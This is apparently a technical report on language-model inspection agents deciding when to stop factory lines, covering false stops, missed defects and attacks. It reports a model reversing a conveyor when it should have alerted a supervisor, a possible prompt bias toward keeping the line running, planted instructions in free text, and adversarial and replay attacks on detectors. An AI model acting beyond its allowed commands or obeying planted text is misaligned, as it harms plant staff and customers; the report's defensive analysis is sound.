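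Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, used language models to tune the controller of a line that pulls a continuous sheet over rollers. Before each change is applied, a simulation must show that it stays within the machine's limits, improves on the current settings and still works if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. After two rounds of changes, the typical tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard predictive controller. The "real" line in these tests was a second simulation with different parameters, although the abstract describes the line as lab-scale. Tests on hardware are left for future work. The paper doesn't name the language models or report how often the runs were repeated.

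Such a filter is useful for tuning but of little use for deciding whether to stop the line. A simulation can predict what a command will do to the sheet, but it can't verify the reading that prompted the command. The second check might reject a necessary stop, because a halted line can't follow its target speed.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an excursion. Gemma 4, an openly available model with 31 billion parameters, ran a simulated factory that places wooden blocks on plates. In one of nine challenges, every block in the first assembly module was defective, and the agents had to work out from failed inspections that they should use the second module. A single agent controlling the whole factory did so in all ten runs, and a group of agents with equal rank did so in nine. A coordinating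 agent with a specialist for each module succeeded in only two. In its failed runs, it sent work back and forth between assembly and inspection for about 17 minutes, until time ran out.

The ranking reversed when a section of conveyor reported moves that it hadn't made. The coordinator solved that challenge in all ten runs, the equal agents in five and the single agent in four. A plant therefore can't choose an arrangement by its average score alone. With so few runs, even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 70 percent.

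Xia tested five models, none newer than about 2024, on 100 written cases from a laboratory production system. Each case described a sequence of events, and the model had to respond with a command, which counted as correct if it matched a reference answer. GPT-4o got every routine case right but only 41 percent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors (13 of 32, inferred from the published percentages). The score on exceptions is more relevant to an inspection agent, because its job is to deal with them.

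After further training on recorded pairs of events and commands, GPT-4o answered all 100 cases correctly. But the same kind of training lowered a Mistral model's score on exceptions from 19 to 9 percent. Xia advises such training only where engineers can describe the situations the model will meet, which is difficult for rare faults. In a separate test on the laboratory system, 88 percent of the agents' plans for 50 tasks ran successfully.

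| Study | Where it ran | Trials | Did it test a decision to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz | State maps in software; real and simulated heaters | 20 maps per size for each model; one heater task | No |
| Li and colleagues | Simulation | Two scenarios, repeats not reported | No |
| Köhle and colleagues | Simulation | Ten runs per challenge and arrangement, 270 in all | No, only a delivered order counted as success |
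| Xia | Laboratory plant with people watching | 100 written cases and 50 planning tasks | No separate score for stops |

Only two of the four studies used real equipment, both in a laboratory. A plant cannot tell from these results how often a language model would stop a healthy line or let an excursion continue.

### How the model goes wrong without an attacker

A language model can give different answers to the same evidence. In the conveyor challenge, the single agent solved the same fault in four of ten attempts. Köhle and colleagues had left some randomness in the model so that it would try different remedies. Engineers can set this randomness to zero, as Vyas and Mercangöz did, but small changes in the input can still change the answer, and no two alarms in a factory have exactly the same readings. A few repeats often won't reveal the problem. If a model wrongly requests a stop one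 time in ten on a particular case, three replays will show no error 73 percent of the time.

The model may also invent a reading or a cause. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), general-purpose models that read images write fluent inspection reports with incorrect maintenance codes, the wrong urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. Models can also get calculations wrong. In one comparison by Vyas and Mercangöz, a model predicted that a heater would warm by 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, while the heat equations gave 0.5 degrees.

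A convincing explanation is weak evidence that the decision is right. In Xia's exception cases, human raters gave GPT-4o's reasons an average of 4 out of 5 for plausibility, even though most of its commands were wrong. A team leader who reads only the explanation may approve a mistake. The explanation should therefore cite records that somebody can open, such as log entry 4471 or the pressure reading at 10:38.

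Slow replies are a separate problem. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 took 34 seconds on average to settle on a command and 73 seconds at worst. The pump line makes six pumps in 34 seconds and twelve in 73. The heaters also kept changing while the model worked, so its readings went out of date, which led to more retries and further delay. Newer models may be faster, but any model that reasons from a snapshot of a running process can end up using outdated readings.

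A model sometimes acts when it should leave the decision to someone else. In one of Xia's cases, a conveyor failed to move forward and the model should have alerted the supervisor. Instead, it ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. This was a valid command for that conveyor, so a check that looked only for impossible commands would have allowed it. An instruction in the prompt is also a weak safeguard. Vyas and Mercangöz told their models to avoid routes that had already failed, but most retries produced the same routes.

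Finally, the goal in the prompt can bias the model. Suppose the prompt asks the agent to keep output above 580 pumps an hour and to request a stop "when necessary". The agent can check the output target every minute, but "when necessary" is vague, so the model may produce reasons to keep the line running. None of the four experiments measured this bias. However, the goal in the block factory gave no credit for stopping, so an agent that noticed the bad blocks and halted production would have scored the same as one that noticed nothing.

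The easiest remedy is to leave output targets out of the prompt. The stop threshold already includes the cost of lost production, so a model that also considers output targets counts that cost twice. An engineer can test for the bias by replaying recorded alarms with and without the target. If the stop requests change, the target is influencing how the model judges the evidence.

### Two agents and one picture

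Some designs ask a second agent to confirm what the first one saw. This helps only if the second agent can see something the first one missed. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture* reports that most models of this kind shrink a picture to 224 or 336 pixels a side before analysing it. A crack four pixels across in a picture 640 pixels wide shrinks to about two pixels at the larger size and to between one and two at the smaller. If both agents receive the shrunken picture, both may miss the crack and pass the part, so their agreement is weak evidence that the part has no crack.

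Two agents built on the same model may also tend to make the same mistakes, such as reading a reflection as a scratch. This is worse if the second agent reads the first one's verdict, because it may then explain the verdict instead of examining the part. As with the smeared lens, a check that repeats the detector's mistakes barely changes the probability of an excursion.

A better second opinion comes from different evidence, such as a new picture under different lighting or a full-resolution crop of the suspect area. In one block factory challenge, the assembly module reported success without placing any blocks. A second agent reading the same report would have accepted it, but the inspection station showed that the blocks were missing. Each of the three arrangements solved the challenge in seven to ten of its ten runs.

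A single agent's accuracy at judging pictures depends on the model, and published figures soon become outdated. In *IAD-R1*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured balanced accuracy on six sets of product and surface images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad parts caught and the share of good parts passed, so guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 78.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7 and GPT-4o scored 65.3. A model with half a billion parameters rose from 50.7 to 83.8 percent after training on about 5,900 inspection examples, so a small trained model may be a better inspector than a large general one.

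All of those models are now out of date. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a test of what such models fail to see, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do better than their 2025 predecessors but still make many mistakes. A general test like this doesn't measure error rates on pumps or gaskets, so a plant has to test a current model on its own parts.

### Limiting what the model can do

It is safest to let the model find facts and let ordinary code decide what follows from them. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) applies this approach to bridge inspection. A model describes the damage in words, a simple program extracts set fields from the description, and a fixed rule calculates how urgent the repair is. The rule always gives the same result for the same fields, but it can't detect a false description, so an inspection agent also needs code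 that compares the model's answer with the plant's records.

| Field in the model's answer | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Requested response | It is on the agent's list: alert, product hold, confirming check or stop at the end of the cycle |
| Section and part number | They match the alert that started the inquiry |
| At least two pieces of evidence | Each record exists, contains the quoted value and comes from a different source |
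| Time of each reading | It is recent enough to describe the present process |
| Proposed cause | Nothing; the team leader receives it marked as unconfirmed |

The list of responses should be short and specific to the station. The block factory's software removes commands that are physically impossible at that moment. An inspection agent's list also needs to leave out commands that are possible but outside the agent's job, such as reversing a conveyor. The model should have no other access to the equipment, and the PLC's own checks still apply to whatever the code forwards.

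Once the evidence passes, the code can update the probability using factors that engineers estimated from past alarms, such as the factor of ten for work on the camera. It can then compare the result with the stop threshold. Two notes about the same repair should count only once. The model could still skew the result by citing only the facts that favour one side. To prevent this, the code should always fetch the most important records itself, including the last restart, tool change and change of lot, and leave the model to search the free text. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, and these checks protect against them only in part.

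The model also needs a time limit that includes any retries. With a 60-second limit on the pump line, at most ten more pumps come down the line during the wait, and the plant can hold them all. If the model's answer is badly formed or cites a record that doesn't exist, the code can send the error back to the model once and ask again within the same minute.

When the time runs out, the code must ignore whatever the model has produced. Vyas and Mercangöz describe a design that hands control to a cautious fallback or a person at this point, but in their experiments the system used the last or best available answer. For an inspection agent, the default should be what the plant would do if it had no language model. That means holding the pumps and sending somebody with a gauge on the pump line, and stopping the press if it has a cracked die.

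The designer must also decide whether the model may block a stop that the fixed rule would make. The model can prevent the rule's false stops only if it has this power, but its mistakes can then become missed excursions. A reasonable compromise is to let it postpone the stop for a few minutes while every suspect part is on hold and a person is on the way. If each further cycle can damage the machine, or no later test can find the defect, the fixed rule should stop the line without waiting for the model.

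## How false stops and missed excursions arise without an attacker

A smear on the lens or a missing sensor reading can cause errors in both a fixed rule and a language model, because both work from the same data. The table lists eight ordinary causes of false stops, roughly in order from the sensor to the command. Most of them can also hide an excursion.

| Cause | How it shows in the record | Check that separates it from a real excursion |
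|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Flags at the same spot in every picture | Move a flagged part slightly and photograph it again |
| Changed lighting | All scores shift together, often at the same time of day | Compare the brightness of a fixed grey patch in the picture |
| Worn fixture | The part's outline tilts or wanders between pictures | Measure a flagged part in another fixture |
| New supplier lot | Scores jump at the first part from the lot | Measure parts from the old and new lots against the specification |
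| Product changeover | Nearly every part fails from the first one on | Compare the agent's product code with the PLC's |
| Model drift | The agent and hand inspection disagree more each week | Inspect new parts by hand without seeing the agent's verdicts |
| Stale timestamps | Readings repeat exactly or carry an old measurement time | Match readings to parts by part number |
| Missing data read as zero | An exact zero, or a jump no machine could make | Look at the sensor's raw signal |

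### Cameras, lamps and fixtures

A small change in the pictures can greatly change the number of stops. Suppose the chart of an oven camera's scores has limits at 3.9 sigma, which gives about one false signal in 20 shifts. If an ageing lamp raises every score by one sigma, the rate rises to almost one false signal a shift. If the lamp instead lowers every score by one sigma, a fault that raises the scores by three sigma takes about 35 ovens to detect, rather than about five.

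A cheap safeguard is a fixed target beside the part, such as a grey patch with a sharp black cross. If the patch changes brightness, the lighting has changed. A blurred cross suggests a problem with the lens, and a cross that has moved means the camera has moved. If the target looks normal while the scores rise, the change is probably in the parts. A smear that covers only the part won't show on the target, so the plant still needs a check for that.

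A smear on the lens produces flags at the same spot in every picture, but so does a worn press tool that scratches every part in the same place. To tell them apart, someone can shift a flagged part by a centimetre and take another picture. The mark is on the part if it moves with the part, and on the lens if it stays at the same spot in the picture. This check has to happen before anyone wipes the lens, because wiping would remove the smear.

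Wear in a fixture is harder to interpret. If the fixture only holds the part for the camera, wear causes only false flags. If it also holds the part while a tool drives the screws, wear may also make the screws go in crooked, which is a real excursion. Measuring a flagged part in another fixture shows whether the part itself is wrong.

### New lots and new products

When scores jump at the first gasket from a new lot, the timing does little to show whether the cause is a real defect or a harmless change of colour, because both would begin at that gasket. Someone has to measure the gaskets to find out. A handful of good ones is weak evidence that the lot is good, since five gaskets from a lot in which 20 percent are bad will all be good about a third of the time. The plant can hold the ovens until it has measured enough.

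At a changeover, the line carries two products at once. Suppose 12 ovens stand between the first station and the camera when the PLC switches to a new model. If the agent switches at the same moment, it judges those 12 old-model ovens by the new standard, flags them all and requests a stop. If it switches too late, it judges the first new ovens by the old standard, flags them and again requests a stop. Linking the product code to each oven's part number avoids both errors.

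A changeover can also cause a missed excursion. If two models differ only in the grade of the gasket, an agent using the wrong model's standard may pass nearly everything, and its record will look like that of an unusually good shift. Running one oven that should fail the new model's standard past the camera after each changeover would expose the mistake.

### Model drift

CISA and ASD's ACSC describe model drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data that its training data did not represent. They warn that changes to the production process can affect the model's performance. The name is a little misleading, because a model that nobody retrains stays the same while the parts, the lamps and the camera change.

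An engineer can narrow down the cause by running stored pictures through the image model again. If the scores match last year's, the software is unchanged, and the engineer should look at the parts and the camera. If the scores differ, somebody has altered the model or the program that prepares the pictures. This test can't show whether the model still judges today's parts correctly, so people have to check that by inspecting new parts by hand.

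An agent that corrects for drift by recalculating its normal values from recent production can miss a slow excursion. Suppose the pressure in a glue nozzle falls by 0.1 sigma an hour, and the agent compares each reading with the average of the last eight hours. That average lags about four hours behind, so the difference stays near 0.4 sigma, too small to trigger a signal. After 40 hours the pressure is four sigma below its starting point. The agent should also compare readings with a fixed reference, and a person should approve any change to that reference.

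The joint guidance also suggests applying statistical process control to an AI system's own output. Its example is checking a maintenance system's predicted downtimes for outliers. A plant can do the same with the share of parts its agent flags each day. A sudden rise or fall is a reason to inspect both the agent and the process.

### Stale and missing data

Pumps on the example line pass the camera every six seconds. If the camera's clock runs 30 seconds behind the PLC's and the agent matches records by time, it pairs each picture with the pressure reading of a pump five places away. It may then reject a good pump and pass a leaking one. Matching the records by part number will reveal the error, but a chart of the defect rate won't if the total number of rejects still looks right.

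If a program stamps a reading with the time it arrived, a picture that spent a minute in a queue looks new, and the PLC's check on the age of a stop request won't catch the delay. The timestamp has to record when the measurement was taken.

Sensors can also freeze at a normal value and hide an excursion for hours. A pressure that varies by a few hundredths of a bar will rarely give the same reading ten times in a row, so a simple rule can flag the repetition. Oil in a fryer changes more slowly, so the rule there has to allow for longer runs of identical readings.

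Missing data do the most damage when software replaces them with zero. Suppose glue pressure averages 4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent keeps an EWMA with λ = 0.1. One missing reading entered as zero pulls the EWMA down to 3.6 bar. Its lower three-sigma limit is about 0.034 bar below the mean, so the EWMA stays below the limit for 24 readings: the false zero and the 23 good readings that follow.

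For other measurements, a false zero looks like a good result. If a camera sends nothing for an hour and the database records zero defects, the line appears to have run perfectly for that hour. The software should store a missing value as missing and record the reason. Many industrial sensors already make this distinction electrically. They send a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, with 4 for the lowest measurement, so a broken wire at 0 milliamps can't be mistaken for a low reading. A later program removes that protection if it converts the fault into an ordinary zero.

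### The Hatch shutdown

The 2008 shutdown of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia is a well-known example of missing data stopping a plant. It involved neither AI nor a factory quality system, and the official record differs from the usual account.

*Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, a Washington Post article (Krebs, 2008), describes a false stop that followed a software update. On 7 March, an engineer updated a computer on a nuclear plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a main control system. The update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems, but when the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. According to Krebs, the safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut down the reactor for 48 hours.

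Chatham House's *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* adds that the data briefly dropped to zero and the safety system treated the zero as the water level. But it cites Krebs for the incident, so it is not independent confirmation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes a real loss of water. Unit 2 shut down automatically from full power after losing its feedwater, which replaces the water the reactor boils off. The water level was 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark at the shutdown and kept falling. Emergency pumps started when it reached 35 inches below zero, and it fell to about 60 inches below zero before they restored it. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so roughly 90 inches of water still covered it at the lowest point.

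The notice gives no cause for the loss of feedwater, which was still under investigation. Both accounts could be partly right if the reset data disturbed the equipment that supplied the feedwater. The supply would then actually have stopped, and the safety system would have responded correctly. This is an inference, but it fits the regulator's measurements better than a false reading does.

A false zero can lead to a stop in two ways, and the difference matters when someone investigates the stop. It can reach the inspection agent and cause a false stop, or it can reach a controller that closes a valve and starts a genuine excursion. In the second case the agent is right to react, and loosening its limits afterwards would be a mistake.

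A company spokeswoman told Krebs that technicians knew about the two-way communication between the two Hatch computers but had not yet corrected it, and that the engineer who installed the update didn't know a reboot would carry over to the control system. The company later removed the network connections between the affected servers. A factory can look for the same weakness while the line is idle by restarting each computer that exchanges data with the agent and watching which values change.

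Heavy network traffic can cause a real fault too. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 2006, two water recirculation pumps failed after a flood of data locked up their controllers, as Krebs reports. Operators then had to shut down the reactor by hand. Chatham House explains that each device on the network had to check whether every packet of data was meant for it. An agent that sends large pictures over the same network as a line's controllers could create a similar problem, so the pictures should go over a separate network.

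### Starved and blocked stations

A false stop eventually starves downstream stations of parts and blocks upstream stations, which run out of space for their output. A buffer, which is a storage space between sections of the line, delays both effects.

Suppose the pump line has an assembly section and a test section, with a half-full 60-place buffer between them. Both sections handle ten pumps a minute. If the agent stops one section, the other can keep running for three minutes. In that time, the test section would use up the 30 stored pumps, or assembly would fill the 30 free places.

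| Length of a stop in assembly | Time the test section starves | Lost output at $400 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 minutes | $0 |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | $800 |
| 20 minutes | 17 minutes | $6,800 |

The buffer absorbs the shortest stop completely but helps very little with the longest. After a two-minute stop it holds only ten pumps, and refilling it takes 40 minutes if assembly can run 5 percent faster than the test section. A second two-minute stop straight after the first starves the test section for a minute, and a third starves it for the full two. False stops often come in clusters because the same smear stays on the lens, so a buffer that looks adequate on average may run out during a cluster. If assembly is the slowest section of the line, the buffer is usually close to empty and offers little protection even against the first stop.

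Restarting adds scrap. If glue dries in the nozzle during the stop and spoils the first 15 pumps, each stop costs another $900, even when the buffer has absorbed the lost time. The agent may also flag those pumps as abnormal and trigger a second stop. To prevent this, the PLC can signal to the agent that the section has just restarted, and the plant can hold the first pumps for inspection.

Starved stations can set off further false alarms because their cycle times lengthen and their heated tools drift from the usual temperature, which another agent may mistake for an excursion. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that tighter coupling between actions raises the risk of cascading failure. The agents should therefore receive a signal when a station is starved or blocked, and leave its readings out of their charts until it is running normally.

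When false stops are shorter, less evidence is needed to justify stopping. With the buffer half full, a five-minute stop costs $1,700 including scrap, compared with $8,000 for the 20-minute stop in the earlier calculation. For the $60 pump, the stop threshold falls from 0.36 to about 0.11. A single signal, which has a 0.18 probability of being real, would then justify stopping rather than running for another hour, though a quick confirming check would still cost less. Showing the team leader the picture with the suspect spot marked may therefore help as much as a better detector, by shortening false stops.

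### How false stops lead to missed excursions

People who have cleared several false stops begin to work around the agent to keep the line running. They may dismiss its alarms without looking, raise its limits or bypass it, so too many false stops can lead to missed excursions.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators, increase their mental load and lead to further human error. This warning is based on judgement rather than measurement. On the pump line, if operators dismiss the signal of a real excursion, it runs for an hour and produces 240 bad pumps. If they dismiss half of the signals without looking at them, the average loss per excursion is $7,200 if a bad pump costs $60 and $240,000 if it costs $2,000.

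The PLC already has data on how long operators take to clear each stop, and these times can show when operators have begun clearing stops without checking the part. If looking at the part takes at least a minute and operators clear half of the stops within ten seconds, they aren't checking the part on those stops. Clearing time is a better warning than a survey of whether operators trust the agent.

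A raised limit is harder to notice. Suppose a dirty lens causes a week of false stops, and a technician widens the limits from 3 to 4.5 sigma. The false stops end, and someone cleans the lens a few days later, but nobody resets the limits. The chart now takes half an hour to detect a three-sigma shift that it used to detect in about four minutes. If the shift makes 40 percent of the pumps bad, the line produces about 100 more bad pumps in the extra 26 minutes. A temporary limit should have a name, a reason and an end date on record, and the old limit should return on that date unless an engineer renews the change.

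A bypass also needs a time limit, because an operator may switch off the agent to finish an urgent order and forget to tell the next shift. But if the plant forbids every bypass, people may cover the sensor or unplug the camera, and nobody will know that inspection has stopped. An official bypass is safer if it lights a lamp, starts a product hold and expires at the end of the shift. The guidance recommends that logs distinguish the AI from human users and ordinary machines, which also helps an investigator tell whether the agent or a person made a change.

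Standards for alarm management address part of this problem. Under ISA-18.2, a standard for the process industries, a signal counts as an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator. A message that needs no action belongs in a list for later review. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, describes an average workload of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable.

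The pump line's detector gives about one false signal every 12 hours, far below that benchmark. Yet four out of five of its signals are false, so operators can lose trust in it even if it never overloads them. A plant needs to track both the number of alarms and the share that are real. In its example of a generator maintenance system, the joint guidance requires that erroneous alarms "are rare and provide context, remaining actionable". For the pump camera, the context could be the picture, the suspect spot and the last change at the station.

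Too much trust causes missed excursions as well. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI can miss the same things it does and lose the skill to run the equipment without it. Having someone inspect 20 passed parts by hand each shift counters both problems. If 5 percent of the passed parts are bad, this sample has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one, and over three shifts the chance rises to about 95 percent.

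### A bad batch found late

In January 2019, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC discovered an excursion that began with a supplier's batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC (2019) explained in a statement on 15 February that the batch contained an abnormally treated component, which created a foreign polymer that affected wafers for 12- and 16-nanometre chips at its Fab 14B. The company detected the effect only when the wafers' yield, the share of working chips, deviated from normal.

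About ten days after the incident, TSMC still expected to replace most of the wafers within the quarter and kept its revenue forecast unchanged, according to the Taiwanese news site cnyes. By mid-February it had decided to scrap more wafers than it had first estimated. AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions media reports of 10,000 to 30,000 affected wafers, but says that TSMC never confirmed a number.

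The cost depends on what one counts. The electronics journalist Peter Clarke reported in *TSMC hit for $550 million by sub-standard photoresist* an expected drop of about $550 million in first-quarter revenue. Replacement wafers would bring in a similar sum in the second quarter, and TSMC planned to move about $230 million of other revenue forward. In its first-quarter results, TSMC (2019) put the net effect on revenue at about 3.5 percent. Its annual report recorded an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly $110 million at the time.

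Using the $550 million as the cost of a missed excursion would overstate the recorded loss about fivefold, because most of that revenue was only postponed. Even the smaller figure would justify a great many false stops on most lines. But a rule that stopped the line more readily would not have helped if yield was the first measurement that could show the fault, since yield was measured after the damage was done.

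The same limit applies to any agent. Suppose a bad lot of seals reaches the pump line, and the leak shows only in a test six hours after assembly. The line makes 3,600 pumps before the first result, however good the detector is. The plant can shorten that delay by testing a sample of each lot before it reaches the line, or contain the damage by holding the pumps until the first results arrive. It also needs to record which lot went into which pump so that, when a leak appears, it knows how many pumps to recall from the warehouse.

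## Manipulated sensors, images and records

An attacker can deliberately exploit anything that misleads an inspection agent by accident. The attacker can also choose the moment, watch how the plant reacts and try again, so error rates measured on ordinary faults are a poor guide to how the agent will perform under attack. Some attackers want to force false stops, because a halted line costs its owner money. Others want to hide a process excursion so that bad product ships. Since the first attack depends on false alarms and the second on missed faults, a setting that makes one harder often makes the other easier.

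In *Quality Control Tools for Cyber-Physical Security of Production Systems*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, Elhabashy (2018) distinguishes attacks on quality control alone, which can get good parts rejected, from joint attacks, which also change the product. A joint attack doesn't have to touch the inspection system. In a 2017 experiment by DeSmit and colleagues, the attackers knew how a coordinate measuring machine would check a jet engine bracket. They edited the milling files to change three features in ways the machine wouldn't detect, and the bracket passed. The inspection plan and the agent's thresholds are therefore worth protecting. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place gives attackers material for a more targeted attack.

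Inspection can also expose an attack. Someone who gets through the network defences to change a part's shape still has to get the part past a gauge or a camera. Both *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing* (2025) and *Defending against product-oriented cyber-physical attacks on machining systems* treat quality control as an extra layer of defence. But ordinary control charts are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to avoid them. Elhabashy gives an example in which a chart of sample averages missed an attack that a chart of the range within each sample would have caught. This can happen if half the packs in a sample become too heavy and the other half too light, because the average doesn't move.

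### Where false information enters

| Entry point | How it can force a stop | How it can hide an excursion | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | A mark or changed light makes good parts look bad | Glare or a covering conceals the defect | Hand inspection disagrees with the camera |
| Sensor | A false offset pushes good readings past a limit | The offset cancels out the real change | A part of known size measures wrong |
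| Network | Someone alters or blocks the readings | Old, normal readings replace the true ones | Readings don't react to a change at the machine |
| Training data and settings | Limits become too tight | Defects enter the data as good examples | Stored pictures score differently after an update |
| Text the agent reads | A false report describes a bad lot | A false note explains the alarm away | Nobody at the station can confirm the note |

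A false offset has to start at the right time to stay hidden. In one of Elhabashy's examples, the attacker changes the size of a drilled hole and adjusts the measuring machine to hide the difference. If both changes start together, the good parts already on their way to the measuring machine get the false correction and fail. With 12 parts in between, the record would show 12 rejects in a row, followed by normal results. An attacker can avoid this by delaying the false correction until the first altered part reaches the measuring machine.

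Comparing copies of the data can reveal a cruder attack, in which someone changes only the result shown at the measuring station. The true measurement may still reach the quality database, where an engineer can find it.

Detectors that compare each area of a picture with stored examples of good parts are easy to manipulate through their training data. The score depends on the nearest match, so a single picture of a scratched part among the good ones can make similar scratches look normal. Adding more good pictures doesn't reduce the effect. The plant should keep a fixed set of pictures with known defects and test the detector on it after every change to the stored examples.

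Control charts have a similar weakness during set-up. Elhabashy shows that an attacker can widen a chart's limits by making the set-up readings alternate between high and low. These charts usually estimate normal variation from the differences between neighbouring readings, and alternation increases those differences. If the readings have a lag-1 correlation of −0.5, the intended three-sigma limits end up at about 3.7 sigma. Detecting a two-sigma shift then takes an average of 21 decisions instead of six.

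### Small changes to pictures

An attacker who has a copy of an image detector can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the detector's score. Changing every pixel a little in the chosen direction can change the score a lot, even though the picture looks almost the same to a person.

Three studies measured this effect on public sets of inspection pictures. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) tested a detector that works from a handful of good reference pictures. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors and introduced more robust ones, called PatchGuard and COBRA respectively.

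The table gives each detector's AUROC before and after the attack. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks bad parts above good ones. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a change of 8 steps is about 3 percent of the range. The ordinary detector is PatchCore in the PatchGuard and COBRA studies. In Khan and Krawczyk's study, it is their own detector with four reference pictures.

| Study | Largest change per pixel | Dataset | Ordinary detector: before, after | Defended detector: before, after |
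|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Krawczyk | 8 steps | MVTec AD | 97.5%, 25.8% | 97.7%, 76.2% |
| Khan and Krawczyk | 8 steps | VisA | 91.2%, 24.9% | 89.5%, 61.8% |
| Khan and Krawczyk | 8 steps | MPDD | 78.7%, 32.1% | 76.3%, 59.4% |
| Nafez and colleagues | 8 steps | MVTec AD | 99.1%, 3.9% | 88.1%, 71.1% |
| Nafez and colleagues | 8 steps | VisA | 95.1%, 1.7% | 88.5%, 74.3% |
| Nafez and colleagues | 8 steps | MPDD | 91.3%, 6.8% | 85.4%, 68.6% |
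| Mirzaei and colleagues | 2 steps | MVTec AD | 99.1%, 7.2% | 89.1%, 75.1% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | 2 steps | VisA | 95.1%, 2.7% | 75.2%, 73.8% |

A score far below 50 percent means the attack has reversed the ranking. At 3.9 percent, a random bad part scores lower than a random good one about 96 times in 100, so the detector would flag the good parts and pass the bad ones.

PatchGuard and COBRA both train on altered pictures and make artificial defects by distorting pictures of good parts. Training on altered pictures isn't enough by itself, since it raised PatchCore's score under attack on MVTec AD only from 3.9 to 14.3 percent. Khan and Krawczyk leave the main network unchanged and add a small network meant to undo the alteration. Their defence also scores eight views of each picture, most of them shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score for each area.

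The protection in PatchGuard and COBRA reduces their accuracy on unaltered pictures. On VisA, COBRA's AUROC is 75.2 percent before any attack, compared with 95.1 percent for PatchCore. A plant that installs such a detector accepts more errors in daily use, even if it is never attacked.

Even the defended scores are too low to justify stopping a line over one part. If the scores of good and bad parts follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 76.2 percent, a threshold that misses 2 percent of the bad parts rejects about 85 percent of the good ones.

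A better-informed attacker can also do more damage. When the attack took Khan and Krawczyk's defence into account, the score fell to 67.1 percent on MVTec AD and 55.4 percent on MPDD. One of COBRA's results suggests that its test didn't always find the worst case. On pictures of carpet, the AUROC rose under attack from 60.7 to 84.9 percent, but the worst-case score can't be higher than the ordinary one, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged.

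Small differences between the methods' scores mean little. Khan and Krawczyk measured 68.3 percent for PatchGuard under attack on MVTec AD, whereas Nafez and colleagues reported 71.1 percent with an attack of many more steps. COBRA's figures come from attacks that changed the images only a quarter as much, so they don't show that it is the stronger defence.

### What the tests leave open for a factory camera

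All three studies altered the digital picture after the camera took it. To do this in a factory, an attacker would need access to the connection between the camera and the detector, or to the computer that runs the detector. Someone with that access could often replace the whole picture with an old one of a good part, which is simpler than calculating tiny changes. Tiny changes matter most when a person or another program also looks at the picture.

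An attacker without network access has to change the part, the light or something else in view. The change must still work despite the lens, the sensor's noise and small differences in the part's position. Khan and Krawczyk leave such physical changes to future work. Fixed optics and lighting make the result easier for an attacker to predict, but also make an unexpected change easier for plant staff to notice. A physical change doesn't have to be small, because people may not suspect a drop of oil even if it alters many pixels by far more than 8 steps. The tests therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on the risk to a factory camera.

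The attacker in the main tests also knew the detector's inner workings. When Mirzaei and colleagues ran an attack without that knowledge, COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD fell only from 89.1 to 83.4 percent. COBRA is a defended detector, so this result offers little reassurance to a plant that uses an ordinary one.

The AUROC also mixes two aims, because the attacks in the same test raised the scores of good parts, which can cause false stops, and lowered those of bad parts, which can hide defects. An attacker with one of these aims needs only the matching effect, so a plant needs separate figures for each, measured at its own threshold.

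### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet is the best-known attack that hid a process fault from operators. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how the malware changed the speed of uranium centrifuges while feeding operators false sensor data. According to Elhabashy, it destroyed as many as 1,000 centrifuges between late 2009 and early 2010. An inspection agent that relied on the same false data would also have missed the fault.

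Accounts of Stuxnet usually describe the false data as a recording of normal operation. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls this a replay attack. A recording contains natural noise, so it can pass both a control chart and a check for frozen readings. A short loop is detectable because it repeats that noise exactly. If each genuine reading independently takes one of ten equally likely values, the chance that six in a row match the six from a minute earlier is one in a million. A long recording avoids this repetition.

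The Triton malware targeted safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). In the security firm FireEye's account, reported in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the attacker gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers, some of which shut the process down when their program code failed validation. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* adds that the attacker reached the safety system through the plant's ordinary control system, which was linked to it.

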